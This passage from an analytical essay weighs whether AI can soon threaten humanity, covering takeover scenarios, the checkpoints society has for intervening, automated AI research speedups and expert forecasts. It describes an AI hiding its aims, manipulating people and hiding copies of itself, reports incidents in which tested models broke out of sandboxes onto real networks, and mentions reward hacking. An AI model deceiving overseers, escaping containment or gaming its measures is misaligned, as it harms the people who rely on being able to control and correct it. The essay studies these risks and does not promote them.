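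The calculation changes if a failure can alert someone who then shuts the whole operation down. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt gives the operation away. The chance of succeeding before discovery is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that a failure gives the operation away | Chance of succeeding first, with *p* = 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
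| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

So copies and speed help most where failures go unnoticed, such as when searching for a flaw in a program on one's own computer, and much less with anything other people can see. Real attempts also aren't independent, as METR's repeated runs showed, and no number of copies would help with a task the model never solves.

A human accomplice removes more of the difficulty. Someone who uses an AI to plan an attack can choose the target, reject absurd suggestions and do the physical work. The AI then needs only technical skill, which the learning gap affects least, so premise 1 is false for misuse.

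It is less clear whether misuse could threaten humanity. Few people want everyone dead, themselves included, and an attack would have to reach every inhabited place to cause extinction. Swoboda and colleagues take this risk seriously because AI could help small groups obtain biological weapons that once required a team of experts. Wanting to rule everyone else is more common. In the 2024 post *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher doubts that AI itself poses an imminent threat but fully accepts the danger of one unrestrained group having powerful AI to itself. That could be a disaster for nearly everyone, though some people would still be in control.

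### Resistance that nobody can rehearse

The doubters' case is strongest when the AI acts alone. It would have to defeat governments, armies and companies trying to stop it. No training data exists for this, because nothing like it has happened. Histories of wars and coups would be some help, but they describe people fighting people. A developer could build a simulation for the AI to practise in, but the opponents in it would do only what someone had thought of in advance or what another model predicted.

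People opposing an AI takeover would also be better learners than the AI. They can learn a lot from a single incident and tell everyone else about it. Within about an hour of discovering the July attack, AISI had stopped every run and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It has since redesigned its network controls. A deployed model doesn't change its parameters after a defeat, and every copy has the same weaknesses. The weakness in superhuman Go programs outlasted more than a year of retraining, and governments would have far more to gain from finding a similar weakness in a hostile AI. Good average performance would help the AI little, because one mistake might end its takeover attempt for good.

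Narayanan and Kapoor add that an unreliable AI would never get into a position to threaten humanity. They distinguish an AI's capability from the power people give it. They argue that a system has to prove itself in less important work before anyone puts it in charge of something important, and that a system without common sense would fail at that earlier stage. They therefore expect AI to spread through risky areas over decades. California's decision to bar Waymo's cars from freeways fits that expectation.

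The July test is an embarrassing counterexample, because AISI, which gave an unreliable system too much freedom, exists to study AI risks. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that a system behaves in important work as it did in the trial, which becomes doubtful once models can detect that they are being tested.

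Competition could also speed up the process, as Tegmark warned. A reader of the 2024 post describes how a company's board might make its chief executive use an AI adviser. Each time the executive overruled the AI and was wrong, shareholders would trust the AI a little more. This partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, since the AI would gain power by being right. But a good record on ordinary days is weak evidence of how the AI would perform in a crisis, as Waymo's trouble with a road closure shows.

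A takeover also doesn't have to start with a fight. An AI that hid its aims until people depended on it would meet little resistance while it was still weak. But it and its copies would have to behave consistently for years, which would be hard for systems that sometimes ignore their own notes. Machines are also getting better at handling unfamiliar situations, although the games that GPT-6 Astra learned so quickly had no opponent trying to beat it.

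Premise 1 therefore holds fairly well for an open takeover against alert governments, because the AI would need robustness and common sense in unfamiliar, hostile conditions. The enormous amount of text a model needs in pretraining matters little here, since pretraining is finished before any conflict begins.

### Whether society would have time to intervene

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in July 2023, argues that people would have many chances to intervene before AI could wipe them out. One species can drive another to extinction by taking its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They argue that AI can't do any of these by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and cables, so an intelligent machine would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only after machines had taken over mining,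 shipping, power stations and chip factories. People would have a chance to stop at each step towards such an economy, and whenever someone proposed putting an AI in control of weapons of mass destruction.

AI depends on people to maintain its physical infrastructure, and judging by the state of robotics in 2026, that seems likely to last. Robots can't load a washing machine, let alone keep a power station running. But this dependence protects people only from an AI that aims to keep existing and understands that it needs them to do so. It also doesn't protect against the other half of the threat, permanent loss of control, because an AI that needs workers has a reason to keep them alive but no reason to obey them.

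As Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument, a threatening superintelligence would have to get past several checkpoints, and people could intervene at each one, so people can prevent the disaster. The argument doesn't show whether they would.

Swoboda and colleagues don't expect checkpoints to work once a superintelligence exists, because it could make money in financial markets, manipulate people, hack its way to weapons, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They assume a machine far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning, so their argument doesn't support the claim that an AI with today's weaknesses could take over. Late checkpoints may work quite well against an AI with those weaknesses. In July, a suspicious maintainer and an alert about unusual network traffic were enough, though AISI says that in several cases the margin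 was narrow.

People have to notice a checkpoint before they can use it, and the record on this is mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, which dated from January 2026. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, so such incidents seem to be rare, but the missed case went unnoticed until August even though Anthropic had all the records.

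The safest checkpoint comes before anyone builds a dangerous system. Swoboda and colleagues think people may miss it because new abilities are hard to predict and companies have reasons to play down the risks. They point out that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. But this is weak evidence of what companies would do after a clear warning, because they could reasonably, and correctly, have thought that their next models would not be catastrophic. The harder problem is that a clear warning might come only from a system that is already dangerous.

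### When the fragile system is itself the danger

Richards and colleagues think flawed AI is more likely than superintelligence to kill very large numbers of people. Their example is an automated system for launching nuclear weapons, and they note that the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* was only a set of conditions stored on tape. Bundy raised the same worry about dumb machines in 2017. In this scenario, the lack of robustness and common sense that doubters cite as a reason not to fear AI is what causes the disaster.

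Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption is less reassuring for nuclear command. An army that expects missiles within minutes has a reason to automate its response before the system is reliable, especially if it thinks a rival is doing so. It also can't test the system in real conditions first, and secrecy keeps outsiders from pointing out flaws. But governments know how dangerous this would be, and they can keep a person in charge of the final decision. Richards and colleagues think nearly everyone can agree on that rule.

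An accidental nuclear war could come close to the scale of a threat to humanity. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly by famine. Billions would survive, so the war would count as a threat in the sense used here only if they later died out too, which is possible but much less likely than the war itself.

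Fragile systems could also take over everyday decisions one at a time, in banks, power grids and government offices, until nobody remembered how to do the work by hand. This could cause a serious breakdown, but it is harder to see how it could cause a permanent loss of control, because the systems would have to run for generations without people to repair them, and fragile systems need a lot of repair. Each failure would put people back in charge, at least for a while, unless the damage left nobody able to take over.

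## Whether AI research done by AI could close the gap

The weaknesses that would hamper an AI takeover protect people only while they last, and AI systems already help to develop their successors. If that work produced a system that learned quickly and coped with unfamiliar situations, premise 3 would fail, no matter how long human researchers would have taken on their own.

Patel supplied many of the figures behind premise 2, yet he now expects automated AI research to produce systems as generally capable as people. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he argues in roughly these steps:

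1. AI systems do best on problems whose answers a computer or a person can check.
2. Much AI research consists of such problems.
3. AI systems will therefore soon do AI research as well as the best people.
4. A better learning method usually works on many kinds of task, including ones its inventors never tried.
5. So AI systems that learn inefficiently could discover systems that learn efficiently.

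Researchers don't need to have the ability they are trying to build, so step 5 isn't contradictory. Evolution produced the human brain by trial and error, without any insight. Step 5 needs a great many attempts and a reliable way to tell which ones worked. AI systems can supply the ideas, so the dispute is mostly about whether the results can be checked reliably and how many resources each attempt takes.

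In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says that today's models are not yet general and are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems, he says, but couldn't replace his video editor. He expects a system that is good only at AI research to produce as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

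### Mathematics as the precedent

Patel writes that leading models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. Around October, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

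Without first becoming data-efficient learners, these models overtook people in a field where work can be checked, which is what Patel needs for step 3.

Patel concedes that AI has made the most progress in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. He quotes Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want to understand something, while AI companies want a method that works, and fifteen years of progress in neural networks have required little new theory.

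His example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Many researchers had already seen the value of attention, the mechanism that lets a network draw on relevant tokens elsewhere in its input. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. A tireless AI system that had read every paper might have done so.

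This looks easier in hindsight than it was. In 2015 the pieces of the transformer were among thousands of other ideas, most of which led nowhere, and finding the right combination would have meant testing many. Ord's objection also matters more for the learning gap than for AI progress in general. If known parts are enough to close the gap, the remaining work is to combine them well, which AI systems are good at. But if Byrnes is right that a major learning algorithm is missing, someone has to think of it first.

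### Choosing what to measure

In Patel's follow-up, Cindy Wu objects that the hard part is choosing the measure. A system working to raise a score may find ways to do so without achieving what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Wu thinks that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into precise ones that a system can't game, and that Patel skips over this work.

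Patel answers that good measures already exist. Researchers can check how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could also check whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Improvements found with one measure tend to help on other tasks too. The inventors of the transformer were trying to improve machine translation, and developers got reasoning models working on school mathematics and simple programs before anyone used them for much else. Patel says the gains from training data have come mainly from better filtering and from synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

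The unseen-game measure supports Wu more than Patel seems to notice. Patel calls quick mastery of new games a key difference between people and machines, but nearly three months earlier GPT-6 Astra had learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people. He may have meant larger games. Even so, a research programme aimed only at ARC-AGI-3 would have reached its goal in September and left most of the learning gap open. Pretraining loss has a different flaw, because it also falls when a developer simply adds more text.

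Testers can measure data efficiency by limiting the training text in advance, as the BabyLM contest does, and then testing a wide range of skills. Robustness and common sense are harder to measure, so if Patel's argument is right, automated research should close the gap in data efficiency first.

### How much faster Anthropic is already moving

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

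Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the 80% figure is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

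The estimate is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

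Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely without people. For the measurement, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how large a part AI plays. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the company wants the public to be able to follow how far AI is building its own next version.

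Having Claude grade Claude is a weak check, and the share of the work Claude does doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Claude also collaborates on most of the rest, which could speed research up a good deal more. But the parts that AI does badly soon limit the overall speed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, makes this point in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make anyone 100 times as productive, because its judgement is worse in places and it can't check its own work well enough.

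### Whether Anthropic was catching up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the forum user nostalgebraist offered a different explanation of METR's result, that Anthropic may just have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. The best scores in the industry started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and nearly all of that speedup came from OpenAI. The scores of Anthropic's models show no such speedup in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the best scores should now be rising at four times their original pace, but each company has sped up only once.

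The timing fits this explanation, because Anthropic's scores began to climb faster in late 2025. Claude still led under 1% of the research in February, so it can have led hardly any before then. METR agrees that other factors probably played a part at that stage. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together is also roughly what we would expect if some of Anthropic's speedup came from catching up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention hiring as a main factor, and that one gives as "My favored interpretation" a non-AI factor that Anthropic blacked out.

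But METR saw far more data than its critics did. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the internal data, which included measurements of reinforcement learning and of the compute spent on each stage of training. With that information, METR should have noticed a late start in reinforcement learning, and it still credited AI with most of today's speedup.

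The next year of scores should help to settle this. Anthropic's scores would follow a single steeper straight line if the speedup is a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning, but should keep bending upwards if each new model speeds up research more than the last. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, which would be such a bend. The error bars are wide enough that it could be noise.

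Even a real doubling wouldn't close the learning gap soon. At the pace Patel and Han measured, the 50,000-fold gap in reading would take 34 years to close. If that pace doubled too, which METR didn't measure, closing the gap would still take 17 years. Research would have to keep speeding up to close it by 2030.

### A loop that grows and a loop that fades

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought splits the self-reinforcing process into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). A more capable AI does more research labour. This labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. The increased effort then makes the AI more capable.

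Each time round, the AI does more work, but the easy discoveries are gone and the next one takes more work to find. Whether the loop grows depends on which effect is larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, measures this with a number called *r*:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. In effect, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research and hardware stays fixed, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

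Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and every doubling also doubles the research labour that AI can do. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, twice the labour finishes it in three quarters of the time. If it needs three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long. The table shows both cases and a third in which computing power is a bottleneck.

| Doubling of efficiency | Growing loop: work rises 1.5 times, *r* = 1.7 | Fading loop: work rises 3 times, *r* = 0.63 | First loop with limited computing power |
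|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.5 | 9 | 6.4 |
| Third | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Fourth | 2.5 | 20.3 | 7.2 |
| Fifth | 1.9 | 30.4 | 7.6 |
| Total | 18.3 months | 79.1 months | 33.9 months |

In the last column, labour and computing power matter equally, so total effort is the square root of their product. Doubling the labour with the same chips then multiplies effort by only 1.41, which is less than the 1.5-fold rise in the work, so the loop slowly fades instead of growing. But better algorithms also reduce the computing power that many experiments need, so the bottleneck may be milder than this.

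These numbers are invented. The first loop would double efficiency infinitely many times in 24 months, which can't happen because there is a limit to how efficient a program can be. A fading loop can still change a lot, since the second one makes AI 32 times as efficient in under seven years without any new chips.

Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than expected, because a modest rise in capability seems to have produced much more labour. The findings strengthen the other two stages only a little. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speedup needs another explanation. Progress might take less effort than people thought, which would strengthen the third stage, or the speedup might have come from extra hiring or experiments. Davidson concludes that the loop "could still go either way".

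### Experiments, chips and scale

Computing power matters so much because an idea for a better learner is of little use until somebody trains a model with it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more labour METR's doubling would take if chips don't arrive any faster. If training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra allows for a factor between two and three. If research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing power, that takes between four and nine times the labour. Because the easiest ideas have already been found, Cotra suggests that the current figure is nearer ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

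OpenAI's data give some reason for doubt. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) points out that the company's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, and that each contributor changed about eight times as many lines of code, but that the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. If coding used to be half the job, and combines with the other half in the way Cotra assumes for labour and computing power, eight times the code would make a researcher only about 2.8 (√8) times as productive. A shortage of chips could explain why the number of experiments per researcher has almost stopped growing, but so could a shift from trivial experiments to large ones.

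METR's result counts against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. As Davidson says, it doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. METR reports no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic blacked out its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

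Some improvements also help much more in very large training runs. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times as large. In the past, companies kept enlarging their runs, so ideas became more valuable after they were discovered. If AI researchers worked much faster than anyone could build data centres, they would lose most of that added value, and estimates of *r* based on past progress would be too high.

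Davidson shows how to correct for this. Suppose this year's algorithms do as well with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations as last year's would have done with 10<sup>26</sup>, an apparent 3.3-fold gain. With only the 10<sup>25</sup> operations used last year, the new algorithms might do as well as the old ones with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a 2.5-fold gain. Growth rates depend on the logarithms of these gains, so using the smaller one lowers *r* by about a quarter. Davidson expects the true correction to be small, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, when their runs have grown only a little. But on these numbers an estimate of 1.2 would drop to 0.9, so even a moderate correction could change the forecast from a loop that grows to one that fades. Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed to calculate the correction.

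Research on data efficiency could avoid part of the limit, since experiments with as little text as Kim and colleagues used can be fairly cheap, although their best results were not. But a method that works on small models may stop helping on large ones, as Qin and colleagues found for rereading and paraphrasing. Other parts of the gap take time to test. Finding out whether a system can keep learning on the job for six months takes six months, unless someone builds a simulated job good enough to replace the real one.

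### Better engineering of the same kind of learner

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts much of the speedup. He predicts that in a few years models will be better than any person at engineering large clusters of chips. Agents can easily check how fast a training run goes or how much an answer costs, so he expects them to push both close to what the hardware allows. He also thinks that AI could automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least the choice of network designs and training text for "our current class of models". But he argues that making experiments easier "will not make our models dramatically different in nature".

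If this is right, AI research done by AI will produce cheaper and more skilful models that still need hundreds of experts to teach them each new job. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, raises the same issue in Patel's September panel. He thinks it matters how far models trained by the current method are from the best learner that could run on a chip. A million automated researchers could perfect the current method without ever finding a better one.

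Lambert writes that when agents do the engineering, good ideas become more valuable relative to good execution. A person with an odd idea for a new kind of learner can now have it built and tested without a team of engineers. So automated engineering could help close the gap even if every important idea came from a human. Whether it does depends partly on how companies use their computing power, and making existing products cheaper is a much safer investment than testing odd ideas.

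### What would show that the gap is closing

Higher scores in mathematics, programming or ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether Patel's or Lambert's prediction is right, because more practice on similar tasks raises them all. The amount of research Claude leads can't show this either. JS Denain of Epoch AI, interviewed in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), thought in September that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published by then were not very strong evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration was imminent.

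A drop in the amount of data a model needs to learn a new skill would be much better evidence. To test for this, AI systems would devise a training method, and outsiders would use it to train a model on a limited body of text and video. Testers would choose the skills only after the training, so that nobody could prepare for them. The skills might include operating an unfamiliar machine or keeping accounts under invented rules. The model and adults new to each skill would get the same instructions and practice, and the testers would count how many examples each needed to become equally good and to remain so a month later. If machines went from needing hundreds of times as many examples as people to about ten times as many on most of the skills, automated research would be closing the gap.

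Developers' spending would give an earlier hint that models were learning more efficiently. Developers now buy reinforcement-learning tasks from outside firms for each skill they want to add, and a more efficient model would need fewer tasks per skill. Total spending might not fall, though, because developers would probably add more skills if each one cost less. In October 2026, Lambert found far more firms selling these tasks with revenues above $100 million than expected, and described much of what they sell as low-quality.

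## What the pace of progress implies for the chance of a near-term threat

The pace of progress on the learning gap affects only part of the danger, because some routes to disaster don't require the gap to close. For any date, the parts combine like this:

P(threat) = P(gap closes) × P(threat if it closes) + P(gap stays open) × P(threat if it stays open)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a threat by 2030 is 10% if machines match people in data efficiency, robustness and common sense by then, and 2% if they don't. If the gap has a 50% chance of closing, the total risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%, or 6%. If the chance of closing is only 20%, the total risk is 3.6%. Cutting the chance of closure by 60% therefore cuts the risk by only 40%.

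| Chance that the gap closes | Total, if the risk with an open gap is 2% | Total, if that risk is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, the total is at least 2% however slow progress is assumed to be. Slow progress therefore rules out a threat only if the risk is near zero while the gap remains open, which is premise 1 in numerical form. The difficulty of an open takeover and the limits of misuse suggest that this risk is small, but not necessarily near zero, and nobody has measured it.

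The formula is a little unfair to the sceptic because slow progress also gives people more time to build safeguards, which could lower both risks.

Some sceptics multiply the probabilities of many steps and get a very low chance that the gap will close. The 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gives a 60% chance that researchers find the necessary algorithms in time, then multiplies by nine more probabilities, including those of cheap computing, capable robots and the absence of a major war. The product is 0.4%. One reader objected that the 60% already seemed to allow for the ways complicated projects go wrong, so later steps double-counted some of the same failures. Even if 0.4% were the right chance that the gap will close, the invented risks above would still give a total risk of 2.03%.

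### What five forecasters expect

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, where Ege Erdil is a researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their forecasts and Patel's are about different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
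| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI so good at AI research that a company would choose it over the world's best human team working without AI | Probably in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
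| Erdil | The same kind of explosion | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Legg's forecast has been steady since at least 2011, when he gave even odds of AGI by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. He now separates minimal AGI from full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports. The figures in the table are from November 25, 2026, when Digg reported his latest estimate.

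Hassabis predicted in June 2026 that AGI would arrive in three to five years, and in October he shortened that to two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The far end of his range moved from mid-2031 to late 2029 in four months. He didn't give a probability for the range. He also sets a high standard for AGI. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala describes Hassabis's proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.

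Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expects automated AI research to bring it much sooner.

Kokotajlo's group also revised its forecast in November, after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, write that Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The revised forecast therefore depends a good deal on METR's estimate, which is uncertain.

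In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil doubts that improvements in AI research can keep producing further improvements for long with a fixed stock of chips and real data. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated soon, after which he thinks data inefficiency and similar limitations will "melt away relatively quickly".

Erdil's forecast has also moved much closer. In late 2023, *AI Timelines* gave his median as 40 years for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people then did remotely, compared with Kokotajlo's four years. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives a later estimate, of 2055 to 2060 for American economic growth above 5% a year, which he based partly on slow progress on common sense and on acting independently. He now expects full automation in 14 years, though it is presumably harder than automating remote jobs.

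Any of these events could happen without the learning gap closing. Legg's minimal AGI could still need thousands of times as much data as a person, and a superhuman AI researcher might be unable to load a dishwasher. Only Kokotajlo also forecasts a threat. He thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially.

If we still use 20% for Erdil and 50% for Kokotajlo as the chance that the gap closes, the invented risks (10% if it closes, 2% if it doesn't) give totals of 3.6% and 6%. Raising the 10% to 50% for Erdil alone would bring his total to 11.6%, nearly double Kokotajlo's. How dangerous such an AI would be can therefore matter more than when it arrives, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about both.

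### What surveys of experts add

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* prefers surveys to the forecasts of company founders, who have an interest in making their products sound important. The commenter cites a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human jobs by 2116. This seems to be the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. When Grace and her colleagues asked instead when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the year for a 50% chance was 2047. Machines that could do every task could also do every job, so the 69-year difference must come from the wording. A year earlier, the answer to the question about tasks had been 2060.

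For its 2025 panel report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question didn't ask when AGI would arrive, though sceptics often quote the result as a forecast of a late date. Someone who thinks AGI needs one more idea, and expects that idea next year, would have given the same answer.

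In a newer survey, from late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave an average 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. That is close to Erdil's figure, though his is for a different event. The panel answered before the mathematical results of 2026, so its members may have changed their minds since.

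### Predictions that aged badly

Past predictions about AI give some idea of how much confidence a new one deserves. The table includes sceptics and enthusiasts.

| Year | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | It took 39 |
| 1960 | Yehoshua Bar-Hillel: no imaginable program could work out that "pen" means an enclosure in "The box was in the pen" | True for more than fifty years, but chatbots now manage it |
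| 1965 | Simon: machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | Still not true |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton: deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Hospitals still rely on radiologists |
| 2019 | Elon Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the next year | There were none |
| 2022 | Yann LeCun: a model trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | ChatGPT could answer such questions within a year |
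| 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues: *AI 2027*, a scenario with numerical predictions | Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave the last figure in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and revised it to about 75% in July. They were grading their own work, but they deserve credit for making checkable predictions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

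Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides two more recent cases. In April 2025, Bouchard predicted in *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (Yarrow, 2025) that AGI would not even be imminent by then, citing models' poor results on ARC-AGI-2, a test that machines have since largely mastered. In November 2025, in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025), Bouchard asked why language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, and doubted that even a million times more data and compute would change this. Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The following November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, though people set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries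 of math and science research into days* (2026).

The two cases don't refute Bouchard's forecast for 2030, but they make so much confidence in it hard to justify. Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. Suppose the chance would be 10% if Bouchard's theory of why language models can't generalise were wrong. Then even a forecast of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 99% confidence in the theory, which is too much for a theory that fits the past year's evidence so poorly.

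These examples are too few and too famous to give an error rate. But the sceptics' mistakes were mostly claims that a machine would never do some particular thing, while the enthusiasts' were mostly about when machines would take over whole jobs. Closing the learning gap is more like taking over a whole job, so the enthusiasts' record is a reason to lower the estimated chance that the gap closes by 2030. AI might need only a few particular skills to be a threat while the gap is still open, and sceptics have a worse record of predicting those.

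### If one discovery closes the gap

All of this assumes that the past pace of progress is a guide to the future. It might not be if machines lack a major learning algorithm, as Byrnes and Bouchard both think, though they draw opposite conclusions from this.

Bouchard concludes that AGI is far off. Nobody knows how to make a machine learn as quickly as a person. Bouchard sees no particular reason to expect the answer soon, and even less reason to expect it "suddenly, with no warning or lead up".

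Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects very little warning. He thinks AI that learns as the brain does will look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes people. His reason is that language models become useful early by imitating human text, while this kind of AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but going far beyond that takes little more. Byrnes guesses that the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years, perhaps no time at all.

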